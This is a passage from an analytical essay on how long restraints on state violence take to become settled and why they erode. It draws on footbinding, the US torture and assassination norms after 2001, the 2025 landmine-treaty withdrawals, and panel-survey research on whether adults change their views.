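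Most mothers of girls born around 1919 must have been born in the 1880s and 1890s, so nearly all of them had bound feet. They refused to do to their daughters what their own parents had done to them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people keep their childhood outlook for life. But they were not the same women who had bound the girls of 1889, and the figures cannot show how many mothers bound an elder daughter and spared a younger one.

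Taiwan offers clearer evidence of change within people's own lives. According to *What led to the demise of foot binding*, the share of adult women there with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920. At the even rate of replacement used in the previous section, the share would still have been about 52 per cent in 1920, even if no woman who came of age in those years had bound feet. The higher death rates of the time would have sped up replacement, but hardly enough to explain the whole fall, so many women must have unbound their feet. Some may have done so only to obey the law, since Japan, which ruled the island, banned footbinding there in 1915.

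Some scholars doubt that the pledges mattered much. Mackie discusses research by the anthropologist Hill Gates, whose respondents almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, link the custom to the spinning and weaving that girls did at home, and argue that it died out when factories made this handwork worthless. But *Bound feet*, an encyclopedia entry, cites work by Shepherd (2018) that found no connection between handicrafts and footbinding in Hebei, the province where Ting Hsien lies. Mackie thinks that the economic evidence complements his own account, and that the reformers and the elite may have influenced rural families indirectly.

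If mutual pledges ended footbinding, governments might achieve something similar with weapons by making promises to one another. If factories ended it, families gave up a custom that was no longer profitable, and the case gives little reason to expect quick change while a weapon remains useful.

### One third of states

Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate their one-third tipping point for international norms with only two cases, women's suffrage and the land-mine ban. By 1930 about 20 states, roughly a third of the total, had given women the vote, and some 48 more did so in the next 20 years.

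Two successful norms are weak evidence for a general rule, and Finnemore and Sikkink do not compare them with norms that stalled after reaching a third of states. Researchers also identified the 1930 threshold in hindsight, from the pattern of adoptions before and after it, which is much easier than recognising a tipping point as it happens.

Some of the later adopters of women's suffrage were probably new states, with no earlier voting law of their own to give up. If 20 states were a third of the total in 1930, there were about 60 states then, but about 68 had adopted women's suffrage by 1950. If so, the cascade came partly from new states joining and partly from existing states changing their laws.

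For nuclear weapons, a third of states would mean little if it included none of the nine that have them.

### Changing behaviour without internalizing the rule

Centola's result of 25 per cent comes from an experiment in which participants had no reason to care what a face was called, as long as their partner chose the same name. Ye and Zino (2024) point out in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* that groups often enforce norms by punishing people who deviate, whereas conventions rest mainly on the benefits of coordination. People who believe in an old norm or benefit from it may also hold out against a minority much larger than a quarter.

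Footbinding involved pain and sacrifice, so it is a harder test than naming a face. It still resembled a convention, because once most families had stopped, a family that carried on would have gained nothing and might have spoiled its daughter's chances of marriage. A state that secretly keeps a weapon after its rivals have given it up, however, may gain a decisive advantage. Unlike the pledges between Chinese parents, pledges between governments are therefore not self-enforcing, and they may need inspections or the threat of retaliation to hold.

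Rapid change in behaviour is also weak evidence of what people believe. Granovetter's last rioter joins because the other 99 have made it safe, and may still disapprove of rioting. Granovetter notes that the process can reverse, as each person who leaves prompts others to leave. A government that joins a ban because its neighbours have joined may likewise comply only as long as they do.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason why people could change their behaviour faster than they internalize a new norm. It distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state and apply by deliberate reasoning, from implicit norms, which people have absorbed into long-term memory through experience and follow automatically. An official can start obeying a new rule on the day it is announced, but will need experience with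 it before obedience becomes automatic. The theory does not specify how much experience that takes.

The abandonment of footbinding does seem to have gone beyond mere compliance. Gates remarked on how permanently the custom disappeared, while other Chinese customs concerning women changed unevenly. But the Ting Hsien figures show only when parents stopped binding their daughters' feet. Some parents may have wondered for years afterward whether they had done the right thing, and the figures don't show when those doubts ended.

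## The case that no restraint is ever settled for good

Some political scientists doubt that a restraint ever settles for good. They point to restraints that governments kept for decades and then dropped within a year or so, and they argue that people go on disputing a norm for as long as it exists. They disagree both with people who think a restraint needs a new generation to settle and with people who think it needs only a tipping point, since both groups believe it eventually settles and stays settled. If the political scientists are right, we need to know how long a restraint stays taken for granted as well as how long it takes to become so.

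### Recognised but still disputed

The political scientist Antje Wiener developed the best-known version of this view, the theory of contestation. Contestation means objecting to a norm or arguing about what it requires. Wiener thinks it never stops, because people with different backgrounds read the same rule differently whenever they apply it. She distinguishes three ways a norm can be valid. It has formal validity if it is written into a treaty or statute. It has social recognition if members of a group, such as a diplomatic service, habitually treat it as binding. It has cultural validation if individuals think it right, judging by their own experience.

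García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, uses Wiener's theory to redefine the last stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle. She counts a norm as internalized while it has all three kinds of validity at once among the people it concerns. They need not comply automatically, and they go on arguing, much of it about how the norm applies to particular cases. Two officials who disagree about whether keeping a prisoner awake for four days is torture may both believe that torture is wrong. García Iommi also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another.

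This affects any claim about how long internalization takes. Under García Iommi's definition, a norm is internalized when the three kinds of validity first coincide. That could be decades before debate ends, and the count may have to start again if the norm loses one of them. A historian using her definition could correctly report that a restraint took 20 years to be internalized while governments were still breaking it. That figure could not be compared with one for a restraint that nobody thinks of breaking.

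### Torture after 2001

The American ban on torture is the most studied case of a norm that seemed internalized and then failed. In *How Norms Die* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Kutz describes a deeply internalized norm as a filter that keeps some options from coming to mind.

Kutz lists four signs that a norm is dying. Officials start to discuss options that were always physically possible but nobody used to raise. They stop treating the rule as absolute and begin to weigh it against other considerations. Later they talk about the rule and its enforcement mainly as obstacles to get around. Finally, nobody mentions it, even as a formality.

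American police routinely tortured suspects until the 1940s and 1950s, when the practice became a scandal. The United States signed the UN Convention against Torture under President Reagan, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a specific federal crime. According to Kutz, the armed forces and the CIA stopped torturing prisoners themselves partly because interrogators feared prosecution, had been taught that torture was forbidden, and took pride in getting information without it. Officials also believed that if Americans tortured prisoners, enemies would torture captured Americans. The Clinton administration did hand captives over to allies who used torture, but Kutz sees its wish to keep the practice at a distance as evidence that the norm had taken hold at home. He estimates that the norm lasted at least fifteen years.

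The restraint on torture broke down soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone, presumably Vice President Dick Cheney, told the CIA to "take the gloves off". Two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, had designed a programme that taught American soldiers to resist torture, and they turned it into a set of interrogation methods. These included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Justice Department lawyers wrote memoranda that interrogators could later use as a defence in court. Between 2002 and 2007 American interrogators abused hundreds of detainees. The Bush administration closed the interrogation programme in 2007, and President Obama formally banned such methods in January 2009.

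Public opinion also moved. In November 2001, 66 per cent of Americans told pollsters they could not envision any situation in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. In 2004, after news of abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, 32 per cent said torture was never justified. That figure fell to 25 per cent by 2009 and was 15 per cent in the 2016 Reuters poll that Jurkovich cites. The 2001 question was worded differently, so the size of the first drop is uncertain, but generational turnover cannot explain much of it. Assuming even turnover, new adults replaced less than 5 per cent of the population between late 2001 and 2004. Many of the rest must have changed their minds or never firmly opposed torture.

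McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, argues that senior US officials both broke the rule against torture and tried to change what Americans thought it required, by presenting torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror. He calls these officials norm revisionists. In his account they succeeded at home, where torture became normal and acceptable. Acceptance of the norm remained high elsewhere, though he fears that further torture by liberal states could endanger it there too. He concludes that moral norms many people take for granted "may prove shallow and fleeting".

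In a 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found McKeown's evidence for this thin. She wrote that he relied heavily on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other governments would be better evidence about an international norm. She also suggested that a respected state that breaks a norm may damage its own standing and leave the norm intact. Sikkink and Averell Schmidt later reached a similar view. They accept that many Americans no longer regard torture as taboo, but find the effect on the international norm less clear.

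Alternatively, the ban may always have had an unspoken exception for emergencies, which nobody had needed before 2001. Kutz replies that the military and FBI taught in training that the ban was absolute, and that nobody publicly argued for an exception until after the attacks. But his evidence comes from years when obeying the ban required little sacrifice, so an unspoken exception could have gone unnoticed.

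### Assassination, and why democracies may lose norms easily

The norm against assassination is much older. The Republic of Venice planned or attempted about two hundred assassinations between 1415 and 1525, but European practice changed in the seventeenth century. Rulers realised that killing one another put them all in danger, and strong states with large armies had little need of a method that favoured weaker ones. In 1863 the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, condemned rewards for assassinating enemies as "relapses into barbarism".

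The United States broke the norm against assassination in the 1960s, when the CIA tried to kill Fidel Castro and ran a programme of targeted killing in Vietnam. After a congressional investigation, President Ford banned political assassination in 1976. By July 2001 the norm had recovered so well that the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's killing of Palestinian militants, and in a poll the next month 68 per cent of Americans disapproved of it. The first reported American drone strike on an al-Qaeda suspect was in Yemen in 2002. By 2014 the United States had carried out roughly 390 strikes in Pakistan and more than 1,000 in Afghanistan, and 66 per cent of American voters supported drone strikes abroad. Some of the difference between the two polls may be because people judge their own government more kindly than a foreign one.

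Kutz thinks the norms against torture and assassination both gave way to what he calls the utilitarianism of fear. Officials who had been choosing among permitted options began to consider every option and compare the lives each might save. If an attack could be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of preventing it seemed to justify anything. Officials abandoned the ban on torture in a panic, despite resistance from military lawyers and interrogators. Drone strikes relied on a new technology, and officials adopted them more calmly and with little military opposition. The assassination ban was also legally weaker, since it rested on a presidential order and had no criminal penalty of its own.

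Kutz concludes that democracies are "both fertile and toxic" for such norms. Democracies adopt restraints readily because voters respond to humanitarian campaigns. But the people who internalize a restraint on force most deeply are professionals, such as interrogators and officers, and they take orders from politicians who answer to the same voters. When voters are frightened, politicians can overrule the professionals. If Kutz is right, a government can train its officers in a restraint for decades and still abandon it within a year, because the ministers above them never had the same training.

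Two norms in one country after one shock are narrow evidence for Kutz's claim about democracies in general. He does not compare democracies with autocracies that adopted similar restraints, so his cases cannot show that democracies lose such restraints more easily.

### The rise of the landmine ban and the withdrawals from it

The ban on anti-personnel mines had a much faster start. Campaign groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 and persuaded governments to treat the mines as a humanitarian matter rather than a military one. The Ottawa treaty, which bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, opened for signature in December 1997 and entered into force in 1999. By 2025 it had 166 members. The United States never joined, but it stopped producing new mines. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country used anti-personnel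 mines only once in the following decades, in Afghanistan in 2002.

Russia, which had never joined the mine ban treaty, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and used mines widely there. In March 2025 Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (Human Rights Watch 2025) calls that step unprecedented. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban treaty, citing growing threats to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

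All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and each had to wait six months before leaving. The three Baltic states left on 27 December, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. On the day Lithuania left, its defence minister said it had decided to leave because it needed to strengthen deterrence and defence, according to Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025). Opponents thought leaving would bring little military gain. Human Rights Watch argued that mines could do more harm to the countries' own citizens than to an invader, and 101 Nobel laureates signed an appeal in defence of the treaty.

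Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not allow this, and it does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting in Geneva that December. They expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this wording too weak. On 2 December the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let commanders use some banned mines anywhere in the world.

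The treaty now has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined after the withdrawals began. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use of anti-personnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, and says that mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked governments to recommit to the ban, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

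### Whether fast adoption makes a restraint shallow

Norms much older than the mine ban have also given way. Governments condemned torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, more than fifty years before the CIA's programme began. The Lieber Code condemned assassination 139 years before the first American drone strike on an al-Qaeda suspect. Governments' quick acceptance of the mine ban may therefore not be the only reason it gave way, although five years is very short for an international norm and many members had little reason to use mines when they joined.

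The mine ban looks more durable than the torture convention if the count starts at ratification. Lithuania joined the mine ban in 2003, according to Free Press Journal's *Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*, so it stayed in for 22 years. The United States began torturing prisoners eight years after it ratified the torture convention.

In both cases the norm failed when breaking it suddenly looked useful for national security. The five states that left the mine ban all lie on or near Russia's border, and hardly any members farther from Russia had faced a comparable test. Danger alone does not explain why they left, though, since Norway also borders Russia and did not leave. Kutz mentions that the norm against mutilating the dead survived the same wars in which the ban on torture collapsed. American soldiers in the Pacific during the Second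 World War took the ears of dead enemies as trophies, but Kutz thinks soldiers in Iraq had deeply internalized the norm. It was probably easier to keep because mutilation gave them no military advantage.

These cases show that a long history is not enough to protect a restraint, and they count against the idea that a restraint is safe with people who grew up under it. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that the Finnish armed forces planned to start training conscripts to use anti-personnel mines in 2026. A 19-year-old conscript that year was born about a decade after the treaty banning the mines opened for signature. The cases cannot show how often settled restraints fail, because scholars chose them for having failed.

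### Norms that return in altered form

Percy and Sandholtz argue in *Why norms rarely die* (2022) that reports of dead norms rest on two mistakes. Scholars study each norm on its own, although norms belong to wider structures that help them recover. They also measure a norm's strength by compliance, although compliance rises and falls and a norm can survive a great deal of violation. Percy and Sandholtz re-examine the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that governments must formally declare war, all of which others had pronounced dead or dying. They find that each norm became obsolete, changed, or was replaced by another. They think a norm disappears completely only if the part of social life it governs disappears too.

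The ban on torture fits this account fairly well. The Geneva Conventions, human rights treaties, American criminal law and the military code all prohibited torture in some form, so the government did not have to rebuild the norm from nothing in 2009. Kutz himself allows that norms can lie dormant and revive. The norm against assassination had already revived once, in 1976.

But Percy and Sandholtz define death as ceasing to exist in any form, which makes it rare almost by definition. A restraint can survive in their sense and still fail to restrain anyone when it matters. The norm against torture did not protect the people whom American interrogators abused between 2002 and 2007. Recovery matters more for some restraints than for others, and it would matter least for a weapon whose first use could do irreversible damage.

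How precisely a norm is worded may affect whether governments reinterpret it or abandon it. The political scientists Panke and Petersohn argue that when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders, a precise norm disappears if circumstances change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. They expect a vague norm in stable circumstances to survive. The mine ban is precise, so a government that wanted mines again had to leave the treaty. The definition of torture is less precise, so American lawyers could claim to respect the ban while permitting methods such as waterboarding.

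### Telling erosion from a temporary breach

A single violation looks much the same whether a norm is eroding or will soon recover, but the violator's explanation is one useful clue. A government that hides or denies what it did still expects people to condemn it, while one that claims a right to do it is trying to change the norm. Carpenter wondered whether activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects might be making things worse, since an open claim could hurt the norm more than a secret practice. The torture programme was secret, and officials called it "enhanced interrogation", which suggests that they still felt pressure from the norm. But their lawyers also treated the law as an obstacle to get around, which is the third of Kutz's signs.

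If officials drop the option again once the danger recedes, and the state punishes those who used it, the breach was probably temporary. The American government did stop torturing prisoners, but Kutz found that, apart from a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib, nobody in the military or the CIA had faced criminal punishment. Public acceptance of torture kept rising after the official ban returned. The norm might have looked dead in 2003 and restored in 2009, but on this evidence official policy had recovered by 2009 while public belief had not.

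It is too early to tell for landmines. The five governments gave the required notice and explained their reasons, which suggests that they still took the treaty seriously as law. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, has asked the Baltic states to keep following the treaty's norms even outside it. But Poland, Finland and Lithuania now intend to start producing mines, though Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*. Factories and trained conscripts will make the change harder to reverse.

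If the five states rejoined after the threat from Russia eased, that would be good evidence that the breach was temporary, but this could take decades to happen. Evidence of erosion might appear sooner, if states with no dangerous neighbour also began to leave.

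## Do adults change their minds, or are they replaced?

The three views disagree first about how often adults permanently change their minds. Sociologists have tried to measure this with panel surveys, but most of the questions concern domestic matters such as religion, race and public spending, so the results apply to international restraints only by analogy.

### Telling a lasting change from a passing one

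Suppose a man tells an interviewer in 2006 that his country may use nuclear weapons first, and in 2008 that it must never do so. He may have changed his mind, misunderstood one of the questions, or been in an unusual mood. We can't tell which from two interviews, but Kiley and Vaisey worked out how a third interview can help if enough people take part.

They compare the generational view's model of settled dispositions, *y*<sub>it</sub> = *U*<sub>i</sub> + *v*<sub>it</sub>, in which answers vary around a fixed baseline, with active updating, in which each answer is the last one plus a change that lasts:

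*y*<sub>it</sub> = *y*<sub>i,t−1</sub> + *v*<sub>it</sub>

Now imagine a large group of people who rate their support for a ban on first use from 0 to 10. All of them answer 3 in 2006 and 7 in 2008. The models predict different averages for 2010:

| Model | 2006 | 2008 | Expected average in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active updating | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Settled dispositions | 3 | 7 | 5 |

If the active updating model is right, people who answered 3 in 2006 and 7 later have changed their minds, and only the 7 helps predict their next answer. If the settled dispositions model is right, their underlying view never changed and both answers are equally good evidence of it, so the best prediction is 5, halfway between them.

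Real respondents give every combination of answers, so Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much each earlier answer helps to predict the third:

E(*y*<sub>i3</sub>) = *α* + *β*[*φy*<sub>i2</sub> + (1 − *φ*)*y*<sub>i1</sub>]

Here *β* measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, *φ* is the share of the weight that goes to the more recent answer, and *α* is a constant that is the same for everyone. If *φ* is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally useful, as expected if people's dispositions are settled. The closer *φ* is to 1, the stronger the evidence that changes in people's answers are lasting.

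### What the American panels show

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which followed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014 and interviewed each panel three times over four years. They found no evidence of active updating for 75 of the questions, about 40 per cent. Most of their estimates of *φ* were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its *φ* of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all those switches had been temporary, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. From the difference, Kiley and Vaisey estimated that 18 people, less than 1 per cent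 of the sample, had made a lasting change.

That figure is probably too low, because the 129 would include some people who had really changed their minds. If 37 people changed for good, and half of the other 220 happened to repeat their new answer, the total would also be 147. But 37 people are less than 2 per cent of the sample. For most questions, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that under 1 per cent of people change their minds for good in two years. Their estimate is not above 5 per cent for any question.

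Small changes in adult opinion can add up. If 1 per cent of adults changed their minds every two years, always in the same direction, about 15 per cent would have done so after thirty years. Over the same period, nearly half of the adult population would be new, assuming the constant rate of cohort replacement used earlier.

One of the three main exceptions was young people, though only on some questions. Of the 108 questions with any evidence of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on 14 of those the young made more lasting changes. For example, Americans seemed to stop making lasting changes in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves after the age of 30. On the other eight questions, older people changed more. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people don't have to think about until middle age. Similarly,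 an official who first has to think seriously about a weapon at 50 may form a view of it then, whatever vague opinion they held at 20.

Public behaviour was another exception. When people started going to church, switched parties or bought a gun, the change was more likely to last than a change in a private opinion. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that something outside the person helps maintain the change. A new churchgoer makes friends at church, and a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it.

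High-profile issues were the third exception. All six questions about gay rights showed active updating. President Obama and other leading Democrats came out in favour of same-sex marriage during these years, and some leading Republicans began to support it too. Kiley and Vaisey think that such public attention can speed up change, but that only a few issues can have it at a time.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked these results with a different statistical method. They counted the same 183 questions separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases that they describe as more than 500 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and active updating in 16 per cent, while the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in all three panels for only three questions, all about behaviour: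 how often people read a newspaper, whether they had a gun at home and how often they went to a bar.

### A shift that the test can miss

Both methods could miss the kind of change that a norm cascade might produce. If everyone's support for a restraint rose by two points and stayed there, each person would keep the same relative position. The rise would appear in the constant *α*, *φ* would stay at 0.5, and the result would indicate settled dispositions even though everyone had changed their mind.

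This probably did not happen for most of the survey questions. Vaisey and Kiley also tried a stricter model in which neither individuals nor the population average changed over the four years, and it fitted 83 per cent of cases acceptably. But the problem is serious for any question on which public opinion was changing.

Kiley and Vaisey found only weak evidence that people updated their views on whether marijuana should be legal, and concluded that cohort replacement was driving the change in opinion. But Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, report that support rose from roughly 35 per cent in 2006 to nearly 60 per cent less than ten years later, and that it also rose among people who stayed in the same panel. Even if everyone who died had opposed legalization and everyone who turned 18 supported it, replacement at a steady 1.6 per cent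 a year could have added only 16 points in ten years. At least nine of the 25 points must therefore have come from adults who changed their minds.

### What longer panels add

Four years is a short time to detect gradual change. Lersch (2023) used panels lasting 3 to 36 years, with up to 18 interviews per person. According to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, he compared the settled dispositions and active updating models with a third, in which each person's views drift steadily in one direction. Gradual drift was the best fit for 297 of his 428 questions, settled dispositions for 112, and active updating for none. Lersch concluded that new experiences can permanently alter adults' views.

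However, the changes he found were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per person in ten years. If views follow a bell curve and everyone moves that far towards a restraint, support would rise from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent in a decade. The replacement calculation gave nearly ten percentage points a decade, although it assumed a very large difference between old and new cohorts.

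Edelmann and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from asking whether people change at all instead of how much. They used 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries to measure how much of the difference between people came from change during the survey. Change was common but usually small, and on many questions it explained little of why adults differed, even over more than ten years. In the United States, college graduates changed less than other people. Most senior officials are graduates, so if anything their general outlook may be more fixed than the public's.

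More recent work puts greater emphasis on change. *Adult belief change* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of *Political Psychology*, concludes that the issue's studies provide "robust evidence for changing beliefs well into adulthood". This conflicts with the older results less than it may seem to, because real changes can still be too small to transform a society in a few years.

The same average change can also come from very different individual changes. Keskintürk and colleagues break average change into three parts that multiply together: the share of people who change, how far they move, and the balance between those moving up and those moving down. Average support for a restraint could rise by one point on a scale from 0 to 10 because everyone moved up one point, because a tenth of the people went from total opposition to total support while nobody else moved, or because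 60 per cent moved up five points and 40 per cent moved down five. The second case would give the restraint a few firm converts, while the third would leave the country divided over it. Keskintürk and colleagues found that sharply different accounts of this kind could fit the marijuana data equally well, and that researchers can rarely tell which individuals changed.

### Same-sex relationships and marriage

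American views of same-sex relationships changed much faster than any of these averages suggest. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who considered sexual relations between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018 (Kranjac and Wagmiller 2021, *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*). Nearly all the rise came after 1990.

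To separate the causes, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how approval varied with people's year of birth and with the year of the survey. They attributed 57.9 per cent of the rise to change within cohorts and 37.0 per cent to cohort replacement. (The estimates come from fitting straight lines, so they do not add up to exactly 100.) The balance shifted a good deal over time:

| Period | Change within cohorts, in points | Cohort replacement, in points |
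|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The replacement of older cohorts by younger ones raised acceptance by between a quarter and half a point a year throughout the period. Before 1991 each cohort became less accepting over time, which almost cancelled this out, so a poll of the whole population would have shown very little change. From 2002 cohorts became more accepting by about 1.3 points a year, and this accounted for 78.9 per cent of the total change.

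This split compares different samples of people born in the same years rather than following individuals, and it cannot separate the effects of ageing, cohort and period. But the speed of the change is strong evidence that adults changed their minds. After 2004 approval rose by about 1.9 points a year, and replacement could have produced only 1.6 points even if everyone who died had disapproved and every new adult had approved. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) used a national panel that ran from 2008 to 2016, and they also consider the change in views of marriage too rapid for generational replacement to be the only explanation.

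Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest several reasons why people changed their minds. Campaigners and the media began to present the issue as a matter of civil rights rather than religious morality. More Americans had a friend, relative or colleague who was openly gay. States also began to legalize same-sex unions, which may have changed people's sense of what was normal. They cannot tell from their data how much each reason mattered. Governments and campaigners can present a weapon in a new way or ban it, but most restraints on weapons have no obvious equivalent to personal contact, because few people ever meet a victim.

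Some of the change has since reversed. A Gallup poll in May 2026, reported by Newsday, found that 65 per cent of American adults thought same-sex marriage should be legal, down from 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Most of the fall was among Republicans, and only 37 per cent of them now supported it. Younger Americans have generally been more favourable than older ones, so replacement should have raised the figure. Unless the newest adults are much less favourable than those just before them, some people must have changed their minds again.

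Attitudes towards same-sex marriage in the United States are not a typical case. Rosenfeld notes in *Moving a Mountain* that most core social and political attitudes there are stable, and that these stand out for how quickly they changed. The case shows that adults can change their minds on a large scale within about 15 years, but not how often such shifts happen.

### Scientists and novelists

Experts might hold firmer views than the public because they have built careers on them. Max Planck complained of this in his opponents. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested it on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

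After a leading scientist died, the number of papers in the subfield by that person's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, which made up for the loss within five years. The increase was greatest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that later ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics, but they drew on more recent research and were less likely to build on the subfield's earlier work.

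This supports Planck's remark only in part. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, and many were not new to science. So a field can change direction after losing one person, without waiting for a younger generation. Azoulay and colleagues also mention earlier studies that found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Their own study counted papers and did not measure beliefs, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

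The eminent scientists did not seem to be keeping rivals out directly, either. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government research grants, and three others had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent figure. The increase was larger when the scientist had been more eminent, and seemed smaller when former collaborators sat on grant panels or received much of the subfield's funding.

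When a respected general who has always defended a weapon retires, his colleagues in the defence ministry might likewise feel freer to voice their doubts about it. But his retirement may make little difference if he has left protégés in the important posts.

Writers show a more even balance between replacement and personal change. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction published between 1880 and 1999. Of the variation between books that the passage of time could explain, the author's year of birth better explained 54.7 per cent and the year of publication better explained the rest. Writers changed during their careers, but much more slowly as they got older. Year of birth matters less than one might expect, since a novelist can keep an old style for life without anyone's agreement. Officials have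 to work with colleagues and follow new instructions, so their behaviour probably changes faster than a novelist's style.

### Which restraints should follow which pattern

The surveys suggest that the public will be slow to accept a restraint on something it rarely thinks about. A ban on an obscure weapon gives most adults no reason to revise their general views about war. Support for it should grow mainly as younger people replace older ones, provided that someone teaches the young to support it. In the earlier calculation, it took about 52 years from the time the first cohort raised with the restraint turned 18 until 80 per cent of adults accepted it.

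A restraint that becomes a major public issue can spread faster, particularly if political leaders change their position. Most of the change within cohorts in attitudes to same-sex relationships took place between 2002 and 2018. But adults who come to support a restraint can later turn against it. Torture was also the subject of intense public argument in the United States, and the share of Americans saying it was never justified was still falling 15 years after the attacks of September 2001. That looks more like people continuing to change their minds than a brief fright after which they returned to their earlier views, although the polls cannot prove it because they questioned different people each time.

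Restraints on new weapons may follow another pattern, because settled dispositions can impede a restraint only if people already have some that bear on it. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that people may keep updating their views on a new issue, as some did about vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Adults of every age might therefore form a view of an unfamiliar weapon at about the same time. However, many would probably judge it by what they already believed about war, technology or their government, and those beliefs may be much harder to change.

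For governments, the nearest equivalent to joining a church or buying a gun is a change with lasting effects, such as closing a factory, destroying a stockpile or setting up an inspectorate. Such changes can keep officials complying until their opinions change, or even if they never do. They make it slower and more expensive to break the rule, but they can be reversed. Poland had destroyed its landmines before it decided to leave the mine ban.

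People can also have a settled disposition towards a restraint without taking it for granted. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 questions from ten panels and found that attitudes were stable on average over the long term but often very unstable in the short term. In the model's notation, *U* may favour restraint while *v* still varies a great deal from year to year. This hardly matters for a survey, because the variations average out, but an official who opposes nuclear use in nine years out of ten could order a strike in the tenth. Officials take a restraint for granted only if their baseline favours it and a crisis cannot move them far from that baseline.

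This evidence is only an indirect guide to what officials will do. Officials are few, their superiors choose them partly for their views, they receive secret information, and an election can replace many of them at once. On gay rights, some political leaders changed their position before much of the public did, so public opinion may follow a change among the elite instead of predicting it. Officials also act against their own preferences. A pollster in March 1953 would have recorded Eisenhower as willing to use atomic weapons in Korea, but he did not use them.

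## How long past restraints took

Opinion surveys go back only a few decades, too short a time to follow a restraint from its first campaign to general acceptance. Historical records cover the whole process, but their dates are rougher. In the table, a restraint survives a hard test if it holds despite a strong reason to break it. Scholars have measured the spread of women's suffrage better than that of any restraint, though suffrage is not itself a restraint because it required governments to grant something.

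| Case | First organised demand | Tipping point | Near-universal formal acceptance | First hard test survived | Taken for granted now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's suffrage | 1848 | 1930 or somewhat earlier | About 1971 | No comparable test | Yes, almost everywhere |
| Ban on the slave trade | 1787 | Mid-1840s | 1890 | From 1807, when Britain kept its ban while rivals profited | Yes, for open trade |
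| Abolition of slavery | 1823 | About 1848–1865 | 1981 | None clear | Yes for legal ownership, no for forced labour |
| Ban on chemical weapons | 1899 | 1925 | 1993 | 1939–1945, on European battlefields | By most governments |
| Ban on territorial conquest | 1918 | 1945 | 1945 | None clear | No |
| Ban on landmines | 1992 | 1997 | Not reached | None clear | No |
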